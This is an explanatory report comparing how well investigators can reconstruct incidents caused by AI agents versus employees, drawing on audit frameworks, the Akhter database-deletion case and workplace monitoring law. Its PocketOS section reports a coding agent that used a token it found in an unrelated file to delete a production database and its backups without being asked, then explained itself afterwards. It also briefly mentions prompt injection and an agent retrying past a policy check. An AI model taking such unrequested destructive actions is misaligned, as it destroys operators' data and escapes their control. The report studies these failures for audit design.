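# Forensic auditability of AI agents and human employees compared

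## What an investigator has to establish, and the terms used

Forensic auditability is the degree to which an actor's conduct leaves evidence from which someone can later reconstruct and judge it. Inside a company, the actor used to be an employee or an outsider with an employee's password. Now that companies give language models access to mail, files and databases, it may also be an AI agent. People and agents leave different evidence. Suppose a customer file has been emailed outside the company to someone who should never have had it, and the recipient has reported it. Would an investigator be better able to reconstruct and judge what happened if an employee had sent the file, or if an agent had?

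### How an agent sends a file, and how a person does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, observe the results and choose the next action. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, the agent runtime, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and usually writes the log. The model's context is everything it has as input when it chooses an action: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the documents opened so far and the results of earlier actions. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system receives instructions, retrieves further context based on them, processes that context, possibly takes an action,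 and returns a response. It may repeat this cycle several times before it finishes.

The model acts through tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. For the customer file it might look like this, with the result underneath (all names invented):

```
{"tool": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "j.moreau@outside-firm.example",
               "subject": "Renewal list",
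               "attachment": "customers_2026.csv"}}

{"status": "sent", "message_id": "8841",
 "sent_at": "2026-11-12T14:02:13Z"}
```

The runtime passes the request to the mail system, receives the result, and adds it to the context before it runs the model again. The call is typed, meaning its name and arguments must fit a declared format, so software can read the record. If someone kept the calls, an investigator can use a short query to list every attachment this agent sent outside the company in November. The calls may be stored in a session transcript, which is the sequence of messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results from one agent session. They may also be in an audit log, which is a record of events kept for later examination and often holds much less than a transcript.

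An employee who sends the same file opens the customer database in a browser, filters a list and clicks Export. The employee then starts an email, types the first letters of a name, accepts the address that the mail program suggests, attaches the file from the downloads folder and clicks Send. These steps are all UI activity, meaning what a person does through a screen. In an ordinary office, no single system records the whole sequence. The database may log an export, the laptop a new file and the mail server a message with an attachment, and the investigator has to match these records by time and account name. Whether the employee typed the full address or accepted a wrong suggestion may matter a great deal. Only user activity monitoring, which records what an employee does on a computer and can include keystrokes and screen images, would show which happened.

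The contrast is a little less clear than the example suggests. The mail server logs much the same message whether an agent or an employee sent it, so the agent's advantage is mostly in the record of the steps before sending. Some agents also operate a screen, and a call may then contain little more than the coordinates of a click.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same incident. In its example, an agent working for a person looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email. A day later, whoever received the message complains that it revealed information it should have left out. To explain what an investigator then needs, the paper distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably.

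Accountability is the aim: someone examining the system afterwards can tell whether it complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what is responsible. Auditability is the system's capacity to support this by producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. A company can audit a highly auditable system badly, but even a good audit cannot make up for a system that kept no evidence, hence the thesis that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The definitions were written for agents, but they also fit an employee if "the system" means the workplace software through which the employee acted.

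Before an audit can end in a defensible verdict, on their account, the auditor has to answer five questions:

- What happened?
- In what context did it happen?
- Did it comply with policy?
- Who was responsible?
- Is the evidence trustworthy?

An audit verdict can be written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever guarantees the integrity of the record. Each element has its own metrics.

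Any one of the five can fail while the others hold. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data returned, so the investigator knows little more than that a query took place. Or suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether it complied from the start or was a retry that got around the rule.

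On compliance, Nian and colleagues allow a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate", for cases where the record is insufficient to decide. Compliance with a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval is undecidable if the log has no field for approvals, however many events it contains. To establish responsibility, an investigator traces the delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and services through which authority for an action passed. The chain is broken if one agent hands a task to another and the log names only the agent that made the final call. All of these answers depend on the integrity of the record. Ideally it is tamper-evident, meaning that an examiner can detect later changes to it.

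### The question the framework leaves out

The five questions concern what Nian and colleagues call policy-relevant actions: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Nian and colleagues explicitly exclude the model's internal states. The five do not include a separate question about why the actor took an action, and the verdict does not include a reason.

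The paper considers whether the list needs a sixth question and argues that any candidate either reduces to one of the five or, like privacy, is a constraint on how to design an audit. It treats interpretability, the candidate closest to the question of why, as largely a matter of how completely the log records each action. This works for the policies the paper covers, which are structural, meaning that a machine can check them against the record. Whether an approval preceded an email, for example, does not depend on anyone's reasons. But a complete set of fields for the call above would still not explain why the file went to Moreau. The paper acknowledges that it offers no formal proof that five questions suffice, and that it excludes policies whose application depends on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer.

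Older audit standards also omit the reason for an action. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, audit records should support investigations after an incident. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the catalogue's rule on what each record must establish: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. For human users the omission did little harm, presumably because an investigator could look for the reason elsewhere, starting with the person. The NIST catalogue provides for combining audit records with nontechnical sources, such as records of earlier policy violations, and notes that organisations generally do so only once they suspect someone.

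Writers on agents disagree about whether the log should now also record the reason for an action. *Right to History* (2026) sets three tests for an agent's record, which are that people can know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds. None of these tests requires the record to show why the agent acted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a sample record for one agent's request to another, with fields for the caller, the task, the skill used, the permissions and the outcome, but not for the reason.

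*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns, calls for recording why the agent decided to act. Its sample code stores a timestamp, a session number, the function name, the phase of the call and a description of any error, but not the reason for the action, which illustrates how much easier the requirement is to state than to meet. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) goes further and prescribes "decision journals" that include reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. These traces help only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they state the factors that actually produced the action. Booth and colleagues treat the matter as open and ask industry how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence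 was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

The investigator of the customer file also needs to know why the actor did it, which adds a sixth question to the five here. The employee may have accepted the wrong address, obeyed a manager, believed a fraudster, or taken the list to a new employer. The agent may have followed an ambiguous request, picked the wrong Moreau from a directory, or fallen for a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Any of these can lead to the same sent message, but they call for different remedies and put the blame on different people.

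### The case for each side

One position holds that typed, logged calls make agents easier to audit than people. A model's requests pass through software before they take effect, and a company that controls this software can record every call that passes through it before anything happens. An employer has no way to intercept an employee's decision before the click that carries it out. Nian and colleagues describe one such checkpoint for models, a tool called Aegis, which members of the same group built. For each call, Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and it signs the records so that alterations can be detected. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The runtime can also store the context, which preserves exactly what the model had in front of it, whereas no comparable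 record can be made of everything an employee had read, heard or half remembered.

Defenders of this view also argue that people are no more transparent than agents about their reasons. Human cognition is much of the time "the ultimate 'black box,' even to ourselves", according to Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, quoted in an article on hiring bias from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The article describes an experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than résumés with African American-sounding names. If asked for their reasons, the recruiters might well not have mentioned names. If human explanations are that unreliable, an investigator loses little when the actor is an agent whose explanations are also doubtful, and gains a much better record of the acts. But this argument concerns well-instrumented agents,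 and in practice, Nian and colleagues judge, investigators cannot yet establish with confidence what most deployed agent systems did, whether they complied and who was responsible. Even Aegis captures only part of the delegation chain.

The opposing position holds that a record of actions, however good, leaves responsibility unsettled without a reliable account of reasons. This position can draw on an older and more demanding idea of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation "to explain and to justify" its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition. *Introduction*, the opening chapter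 of a Cambridge volume on accountability, quotes a definition by Olsen that also includes assessing "conduct and reasons given".

An employee can stand in that relationship. The employee may lie, but the forum can question them further, compare their story with other evidence, and impose a sanction they have reason to fear. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but dismissal and fines are not sanctions for it in the ordinary sense, so the duty to justify falls on a person or organisation behind it. Which one depends on why the agent acted as it did. An ambiguous request points to the user, a hidden instruction to the attacker and whoever left the agent exposed, and a defect in the model to its developer. If nobody can establish the reason, each of them can blame another, and the company cannot tell whether it will happen again.

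Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "accountable". Nian and colleagues call a system accountable when an auditor can reach a policy verdict and trace the responsible chain, whereas Bovens requires a justification that someone can question. An agent could fully satisfy the first definition and fail the second. The rest of the dispute is mostly about evidence: how often the verdict on an incident depends on the reason, how much of an agent's reason an investigator can recover from the stored context without looking inside the model, and how accurate employees' reasons are when they can be checked. The first position depends on the logs existing, and the second on human explanations being much better evidence than the model's.

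### The order of the investigation

An investigator takes the six questions roughly in the order in which their answers depend on one another. The investigator first secures copies of whatever records exist, then reconstructs the actions and their context from scattered traces of UI activity for an employee, or from tool calls and transcripts for an agent. The investigator can then ask who performed the actions and on whose authority, and test them against policy. The next step is to check for gaps and alterations, since it is hard to notice a missing entry without knowing what the record should contain. The investigator asks why only after this, because an explanation has to be checked against established facts. Finally, the investigator looks for the step at which things went wrong, and can rerun an agent, but not an employee, from that point.

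## Two deleted databases: one by an employee, one by an AI agent

On 18 February 2025 a software contractor in Washington, D.C., fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. Prosecutors say that within about an hour Muneeb had deleted roughly 96 databases of US government information. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In both cases short commands sent to a server did the damage, and the server accepted them because the credentials still worked. These similarities allow a fairly direct comparison of what an investigator could learn from the computers and what had to come from elsewhere.

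These two cases are an imperfect comparison of a person and an agent. The Akhter deletions were a deliberate crime, and a guilty plea and a jury verdict support the central facts. The PocketOS deletion was an accident, as far as anyone has reported. The main account of it is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a day later during a dispute with a supplier. The brothers also tried to destroy the evidence, whereas Crane reports no such attempt by the agent. Any difference in the traces may therefore be due as much to one case being a crime and the other an accident as to one involving a person and the other an agent.

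### The Akhter brothers

The most detailed source for the first case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the revised set of charges that a grand jury returned on 15 January 2026. It calls the employer Company-1, which Bloomberg identified as Opexus, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. The company supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted some of their data on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. It fired both brothers in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without authorization.

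The events below are allegations from the indictment. It gives most times to the minute but does not cite the evidence for them, so the right-hand column is inferred from the kind of fact alleged. All times are approximate.

| Time | Allegation in the indictment | Record that would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb, 4:50 p.m. | The company disables Sohaib's Windows account | Account administration log |
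| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect to the network and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells Sohaib that he is still connected | Remote-access log for the connections; a message, recording or witness for what Muneeb told Sohaib |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb stops other users from connecting to or changing an agency's database, then issues a command to delete it | Database server log |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a live database of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Database server log |
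| 4:59 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool "how do i clear system logs from SQL servers after deleting databases" | Chat history, held by the AI provider or on a device |
| 5:14 p.m. | The brothers talk about a possible raid and about cleaning up | A recording or a witness |
| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear all event and application logs from Windows Server 2012 | Chat history |
| 5:52 p.m. | End of the period in which Muneeb deletes about 96 databases | Database server logs, or a comparison with backups |
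| 6:22 to 6:31 p.m. | Muneeb attaches a USB drive to a company laptop, copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and removes the drive | The laptop's system records, or monitoring software on it |
| 11:16 p.m. | Muneeb creates an archive file called "source.7z" on the laptop | The same |
| 20 Feb, 8:51 to 8:59 p.m. | Muneeb tries at least three times to access a laptop owned by DHS | That laptop's login records |
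| 21 Feb | "A co-conspirator" wipes both brothers' company laptops by reinstalling the operating system | The laptops, which would carry a new installation date |

Other accounts differ from the indictment. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an independent review placed the deletions during the firing meeting, whereas the indictment places Muneeb's first access about five minutes after the firing. The Justice Department's announcement of Sohaib's conviction, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026), says both brothers deleted databases over "several hours", while the indictment attributes every deletion to Muneeb and puts them all within 56 minutes. The indictment's times are the best available because they are specific and prosecutors expected to defend them at trial, though the jury did not have to rule on each one.

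Investigators dated the copying of the EEOC files to a span of six minutes, which is surprising given how hard the brothers allegedly worked to remove the evidence. The indictment alleges that they deleted event logs as well as databases. Both laptops had been wiped by the time the company got them back, according to the department's arrest announcement, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Someone had replaced the operating system on the laptop used for the copying. Either traces survived the reinstallation, or other software had already sent records of the copying somewhere the brothers could not reach.

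At 5:14 p.m., Sohaib "stated aloud" that "They're gonna probably raid this place". Muneeb answered "I'll clean this shit up", and Sohaib added that they also had to clean up at "the other house". No ordinary computer log would contain this conversation, and the indictment does not explain how anyone captured it. It matters a great deal to the case against Sohaib, because his own attempt to connect had failed and the indictment does not say that he deleted a database.

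Assembling all this took a long time, and the first indictment came on 13 November 2025, nearly nine months after the deletions. Three federal investigative offices ran the case, with help from twenty other bodies. Investigators searched Sohaib's home in March 2025 and later his phone. The indictment lists three laptops, six phones and three external drives for forfeiture.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The computer fraud counts are presumably for deleting the DHS database and taking the EEOC files, since those are the only computer fraud offences in the indictment against him besides the conspiracy. The wire fraud counts concerned a separate scheme in which he used stolen passwords to get into strangers' accounts and, in one instance,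 booked a flight with a victim's airline miles.

Sohaib nearly pleaded guilty on the same day as Muneeb. Both brothers had signed plea agreements and statements of facts. Prosecutors had drafted Sohaib's statement and changed one quotation in it at his lawyer's request. After the judge took Muneeb's plea, Sohaib swore an oath and answered most of the judge's questions. But when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no and withdrew.

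Prosecutors wanted to use the signed statement at trial anyway. Sohaib, by then representing himself, objected that he had felt pressured by his brother and the lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) rejected the objection on 1 May. The judge found that Sohaib could give no specifics, and that most of the pressure he described came from watching his brother plead, which happened after he had signed. Prosecutors could use a redacted version that did not mention the plea. The judge ruled that Sohaib had signed voluntarily and had waived his right to keep the statement out, but left the jury to decide whether the statement was true.

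The Justice Department announced that the jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiring to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password, and possessing a firearm despite earlier felony convictions. The password charge arose from 1 February 2025, when Sohaib queried an EEOC database for a complainant's password at Muneeb's request and gave it to him. Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison. The department announced his sentencing for 9 September 2026, but its case page, updated on 10 July, lists only a sentencing hearing on 16 December and does not name the brother concerned, so the September date may have moved. The page gives no sentence for either brother.

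### PocketOS

PocketOS's customers use its software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider, and used Cursor, a programming tool in which an AI agent can edit files and run commands. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. But the token also gave control over everything PocketOS had at Railway, including the power to delete volumes, the units of storage that hold databases.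 Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token.

The agent used the token to send Railway a single request containing `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which customers depended on. Railway also stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. Crane says this took nine seconds but doesn't say what marked the start and the end.

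Two accounts of the deletion point to Friday 24 April 2026, although one gives a different date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the article later places the incident one day after an announcement made on 23 April. Crane, writing on a Saturday, dates the deletion to the previous afternoon and also to the day after the announcement.

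| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 24 April, afternoon | The agent meets the mismatch, finds the token and deletes the volume | Crane's narrative, and the text of the request, which Crane reproduces |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in public on X. Cooper replies that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" | The exchange on X, as Crane quotes it |
| After the deletion | Crane asks the agent why it did this, and the agent writes an explanation | The explanation, which Crane reproduces |
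| Sat 25 April, morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of who they are | Crane's narrative |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data | Crane's narrative |

Crane wrote the post 30 hours after the deletion. Cybersecurity News describes a "30-hour operational crisis", but the rental firms were already working again when Crane was writing, because PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Everything newer was missing. Crane had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and expected matching the payment records to the restored database to take weeks.

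Railway's account appears in the post only through Crane's quotations. In the quoted reply, Cooper, Railway's chief executive, seems not to have expected such a deletion to be possible and adds that the company had tests for it. A sentence from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", supports Crane on the loss of the backups. Crane is less careful on other points. For example, Crane complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but the post quotes Cooper's reply to Crane's public message.

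Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the volume was shared between environments or reading Railway's documentation. It added that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it had acted on its own to fix the credential mismatch. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given.

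That conclusion is too sweeping. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than the commands the rule names, so it applied the rule's purpose and went beyond its wording. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, but the only evidence that it guessed is its own explanation.

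### What the computers recorded and what came from elsewhere

The deletion is the easiest part of both cases to establish. In the Akhter case, server logs would hold the commands and their times, and in the PocketOS case, Crane could publish the deletion request. The employee's record is about as good as the agent's here, mainly because Muneeb typed commands to a database server. If he had deleted records through a web page, investigators would have depended on whatever the page's designers had chosen to log.

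The agent's record was also less convenient than the typed email call in the customer file example. The agent sent its request to Railway as a terminal command, so the tool call was presumably a general one for running such commands, with the deletion inside a long string of text. A search for tool calls with "delete" in their name would have missed it. The request also didn't show that the volume held live data or backups. Those facts came from PocketOS and Railway's documentation. In the Akhter case, too, information about the consequences came from outside the server logs. According to The Record, Bloomberg learned that certain agencies had permanently lost all public records requests from 14 to 18 February.

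To identify the actor, investigators had to connect an account to a person. Muneeb's connection to the network is evidence that he was the actor, and his guilty plea removes most of the remaining doubt. Identification can be hard without such evidence. The indictment, for example, attributes the wiping of the laptops only to "a co-conspirator". In the PocketOS case, the request carried a token that Crane had created, so Railway's log alone would probably have linked the request to PocketOS and not to an agent. The Cursor session links it to the agent, and Crane never seems to have doubted that link.

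Neither server's access checks could identify the command as unauthorised. Muneeb's access still worked because the company had revoked his brother's but not yet his. His authority ended when he was dismissed in a meeting, so an investigator would need the time of the dismissal to distinguish the first deletion from normal work. For PocketOS, an investigator would need to know what the token was for. Railway's system accepted it for any operation, and only Crane could say that it was meant for managing domains. Crane could also say that nobody had asked for a deletion, which a complete session transcript would confirm.

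The evidence in the two cases differs most on motive. The indictment alleges that the brothers "sought to harm" the company and its customers, and several independent facts support this, including their dismissal minutes before the deletions. Muneeb's questions to the AI tool are better evidence that he meant to hide the deletions than of why he made them, but they do make an innocent mistake very unlikely. Such evidence is unusual because employees seldom write down their intentions as they act. Revenge does not explain everything, however, since Sohaib had looked up the complainant's password seventeen days before he lost his job.

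For the agent there is one source, the explanation it wrote afterwards, and whether a model can report its own reasons accurately is a question in itself. Four points in the story rest on that text alone:

- The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.
- It did not check whether the volume was shared between environments.
- It did not read Railway's documentation.
- Its purpose was to fix the credential mismatch. Crane states this as a fact too, but in nearly the agent's words and without other evidence.

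An investigator with the full session transcript could check the second and third points, since looking up the volume or opening the documentation would have required tool calls. The transcript might also show where the agent got the volume's identifier, which Crane does not explain and which could account for the whole mistake. The assumption and the purpose are harder to confirm. The best evidence would be anything the agent wrote about them before it sent the request, if the runtime kept that text. Crane published only what the agent wrote after the database was deleted.

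## Reconstructing what an employee did

Muneeb Akhter typed his commands to a database server, which made his deletions fairly easy to trace. Most office work happens in windows, menus and mail programs instead. Computers keep traces of this work largely for reasons unrelated to investigations, such as listing recent documents or helping a technician find a fault. Investigators read these traces alongside the server logs.

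### What ordinary records show

The table covers the usual sources on a Windows computer and a company network. Other operating systems keep similar records under different names.

| Record | What it shows directly | What the investigator must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Server or application audit log | An account viewed, exported or changed an item at a stated time, if the designers chose to log that kind of event | Who was using the account, particularly if several people shared it, and what happened to the data afterwards |
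| Operating-system event log | Logins and system events, plus program starts and file access if an administrator turned on auditing for them | Whether the person or a background program caused the event |
| File timestamps | The latest creation, modification and access times that the file system holds | Earlier events of the same kind, whose times the later ones overwrote |
| Traces of recently opened files | The path of a file that someone opened, and often when | Whether the person read it |
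| Browser history | The address and title of a page, the time of the visit, and any downloads | What the person did on the page |
| Email records | Sender, recipients and time in the server's log; the text and attachment in a stored copy | Where the attachment came from, and whether the sender meant to choose that recipient |

An investigator also has to know how each version of the software behaved. A draft NIST review of digital investigation methods warns that the meaning of a trace can change when developers revise the software that creates it. Windows, for example, stores a last-access time for each file, but for years its default settings did not update that time when someone opened the file. Some software also hides details of what the user did. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026), a study of security investigations at a large internet company, found that QQ Browser sent every request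 through a single domain, so the logs did not show which site the user had visited.

### Following one file

Suppose the customer list from the earlier example is on a company file server. At 1:41 p.m. an employee opens `customers_2026.csv` on a Windows laptop. At 1:44 the employee copies it to the desktop, at 1:45 renames the copy `agenda.csv`, and at 1:52 emails it to Moreau.

If the file server logs reads, the log will show which account opened the file and when. The laptop probably also has a shortcut to the file in its list of recent items. Neither record shows whether the employee looked at the customers' details or closed the file immediately.

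Windows does not normally log copying as a single event, and on the file server a copy looks like any other read. The copy on the desktop, however, has a creation time of 1:44 and a much older modification time, because Windows gives a copy a new creation time but keeps the original's modification time. This pattern is a well-known sign of copying, although unpacking an archive can also produce it.

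Renaming a file doesn't change its contents or modification time. The file system keeps a journal of recent changes that may still hold both names, but new entries gradually replace old ones. If the entry is gone, the investigator can calculate a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents, for both the original and `agenda.csv`. Identical hashes show that the contents are the same. If the employee had deleted even one row, the hashes would differ, and the investigator would have to compare the contents.

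The mail server's log shows a message from the employee's account to Moreau at 1:52. If the Sent folder still holds the message, the attachment's hash links it to the customer list. If the employee had used a personal webmail account, the company might have only a browser-history entry for the webmail site and no copy of the message.

With all these records, an investigator could be confident that the account sent Moreau the customer list, and fairly confident of the steps in between. The new file name suggests concealment, but people also rename files carelessly. The investigator still wouldn't know how Moreau's address got into the message.

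### What user activity monitoring adds

User activity monitoring could answer the question about the address. The US government's official definition comes from a 2014 directive on protecting national security systems from insiders. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, the directive defines monitoring as the technical means to watch and log what a person does, at any time, on any device that can access government information. The stated purposes of monitoring are to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations.

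The directive requires every executive-branch agency to have five capabilities. Applied to the customer file, they would provide the following:

- Keystroke monitoring would show whether the employee typed the whole address or only "j.mo".
- Full application content, which includes email, chat, and data imports and exports, would preserve the message even if the employee deleted it.
- Screen capture could show the suggested addresses and any warning about an outside recipient.
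- File shadowing, which tracks a document when its name or location changes, would connect `agenda.csv` to the original without any comparison of hashes.
- Attribution would tie all this to a specific user.

Keystrokes and screen images still need interpretation. *Sharingan* (2024) describes a method for extracting a user's actions from screen recordings with an AI model. Its instructions tell the model to check the several frames after an apparent click, because the click may be the start of a drag or a selection. Keystrokes are also ambiguous, since the same keys can do different things in different programs.

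The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, whose guide to insider threats is widely used outside government, recommends correlating employee monitoring data with information from other sources. The NITTF bulletin likewise tells agencies to feed the data into a system that can detect unusual behaviour. But few employees are monitored this thoroughly. Even within the US government, such monitoring is mandated only on classified networks, according to Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*.

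### Legal limits on monitoring

Privacy law also restricts what many employers may record. The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. When he denied any personal use, it produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him.

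By eleven votes to six, the court held that Romania had failed to protect his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance that it might monitor him, or that it might read the content of his messages. The ruling does not prohibit monitoring, but it sets out what national courts should consider:

- whether the employer gave notice beforehand
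- how extensive and intrusive the monitoring was, with a distinction between the flow of messages and their content
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which have to be weightier for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for the employee
- whether there were adequate safeguards

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued similar guidance in October 2023. It advises employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, to assess the risks before starting any monitoring likely to intrude heavily on privacy, and to monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a crime.

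An employer that follows these rules will usually have records of logins, file access and the sender and recipient of each email, but no keystrokes or continuous screen images, and seldom anything from employees' own phones. It may be able to justify monitoring one person more closely once it suspects them, but by then it can't recover what they typed on the day of the leak. For most incidents, the investigator therefore has to work from the ordinary records.

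### The semantic gap and dependency explosion

Much of the research on audit logs tries to automate this work by joining operating-system events into a provenance graph, which shows how data moved between files, programs and network connections. *LODESTONE* (2026), which describes one such system, gives the example of Microsoft Word reading a file called `Invoice.docm`. The graph records the read and its time as an arrow from the file to Word. If Word writes to a file, the arrow runs from Word to the file. An investigator can start from a suspicious event, such as a message leaving the company, and follow the arrows backwards to find where the data came from.

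One of the two well-known weaknesses of these graphs is the semantic gap. Inam, Chen and colleagues explain in *SoK*, their 2023 survey of this research, that logs from the lower levels of a computer lack descriptions of what applications were doing, which investigators often need to reconstruct an attack. For the customer file, a low-level log might show that Outlook read `agenda.csv` and then sent data to the mail server. It would not show that someone attached a customer list to an email, or what they hoped to achieve.

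What an event means may also depend on what else was happening. Li and colleagues note that if a program reads a file during a data leak, the investigator needs to know which program it was and what started it. If the program reads the same file while unpacking an archive, the investigator needs to know where the archive came from. The log entry for the read could be identical in both cases.

The other weakness, dependency explosion, arises in programs that run for a long time. The operating system can observe a program's inputs and outputs, but not which input the program used for which output. Many techniques therefore infer dependencies from the order of events. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a language for searching provenance graphs, attributes the explosion mainly to this reliance on order. If a program reads m files and then produces n outputs, the graph may contain m × n apparent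 dependencies. For example, if Outlook read 60 files in the morning and sent 20 messages in the afternoon, there would be 1,200 possible links, even if each message carried only one file. Each of the 60 files also has its own history, so the graph keeps growing as the investigator traces it back.

### Linking screen events to system events

A click often marks the point at which a program stops one task and begins another, so a record of clicks can help with both problems. *UIScope* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built on this idea. In its motivating example, an invented office clerk, Bob, follows a link in a phishing email to a page with a "Get iPad" button. The page's owner has placed the bank's real "Transfer" button, made invisible, on top of it, so Bob's click sends company money to a stranger. An ordinary provenance graph would connect the transfer to every website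 Bob had visited in that browser session. Even a graph that picked out the right website would not show whether Bob stole the money or was tricked.

UIScope collects two streams of events. Windows's built-in tracing system supplies low-level events, such as file reads and network connections. The accessibility service, which supports screen readers and similar tools, supplies interface events, including the name, type and position of each button or link. In Bob's case, the combined record shows two buttons in exactly the same place, which strongly suggests that he was tricked.

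UIScope joins the streams by assigning each system event to the interface event just before it. This fails when a download continues after the user has moved on to something else. UIScope therefore assigns continuing activity on a file or connection to whatever the user was doing when the program opened it.

Yang and colleagues tested the matching on twelve applications with little background activity, including Outlook, Skype and Notepad. Matching by timing alone assigned 97.41 percent of system events to the right interface event, and adding the rule about continuing activity raised this to 99.97 percent. Accuracy was lower in the Chrome browser because web pages keep loading material in the background. It ranged from about 87 to 96 percent, depending on how many sites were open and for how long.

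They also ran the collector on seven people's computers for a week, where it produced about 3 megabytes of interface records per hour. In a separate test, it slowed most programs by less than 1 percent, but slowed the file-transfer program FileZilla by 19 percent. They then simulated six attacks modelled on real ones, and UIScope traced all six to their source. In one, which resembles the customer file case, an insider downloaded sensitive files from a server, compressed them and sent them out through Outlook.

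Inam and colleagues are more critical of this type of method. In their survey, they rate techniques that combine logs by time order, such as UIScope, as highly automated but low in accuracy, because programs that do several things at once write their log entries out of order and mixed together. They were judging a class of methods and did not retest UIScope. The near-perfect figure comes from scripted actions in fairly simple programs, so the browser results are probably a better guide to a normal working day. Yang and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knew about the system could delay an action until well after the click that set it up. An employee who scheduled an email for later might unintentionally cause the same confusion.

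A UIScope log would be much more intrusive than an ordinary event log. Yang and colleagues reply that US law gives employers the right to monitor computers they own, and that the accessibility service withholds passwords. But some states, including New York, require employers to give notice. In Europe, an employer would have to justify such a log under the *Bărbulescu* factors.

### Gaps in the logs and newer methods

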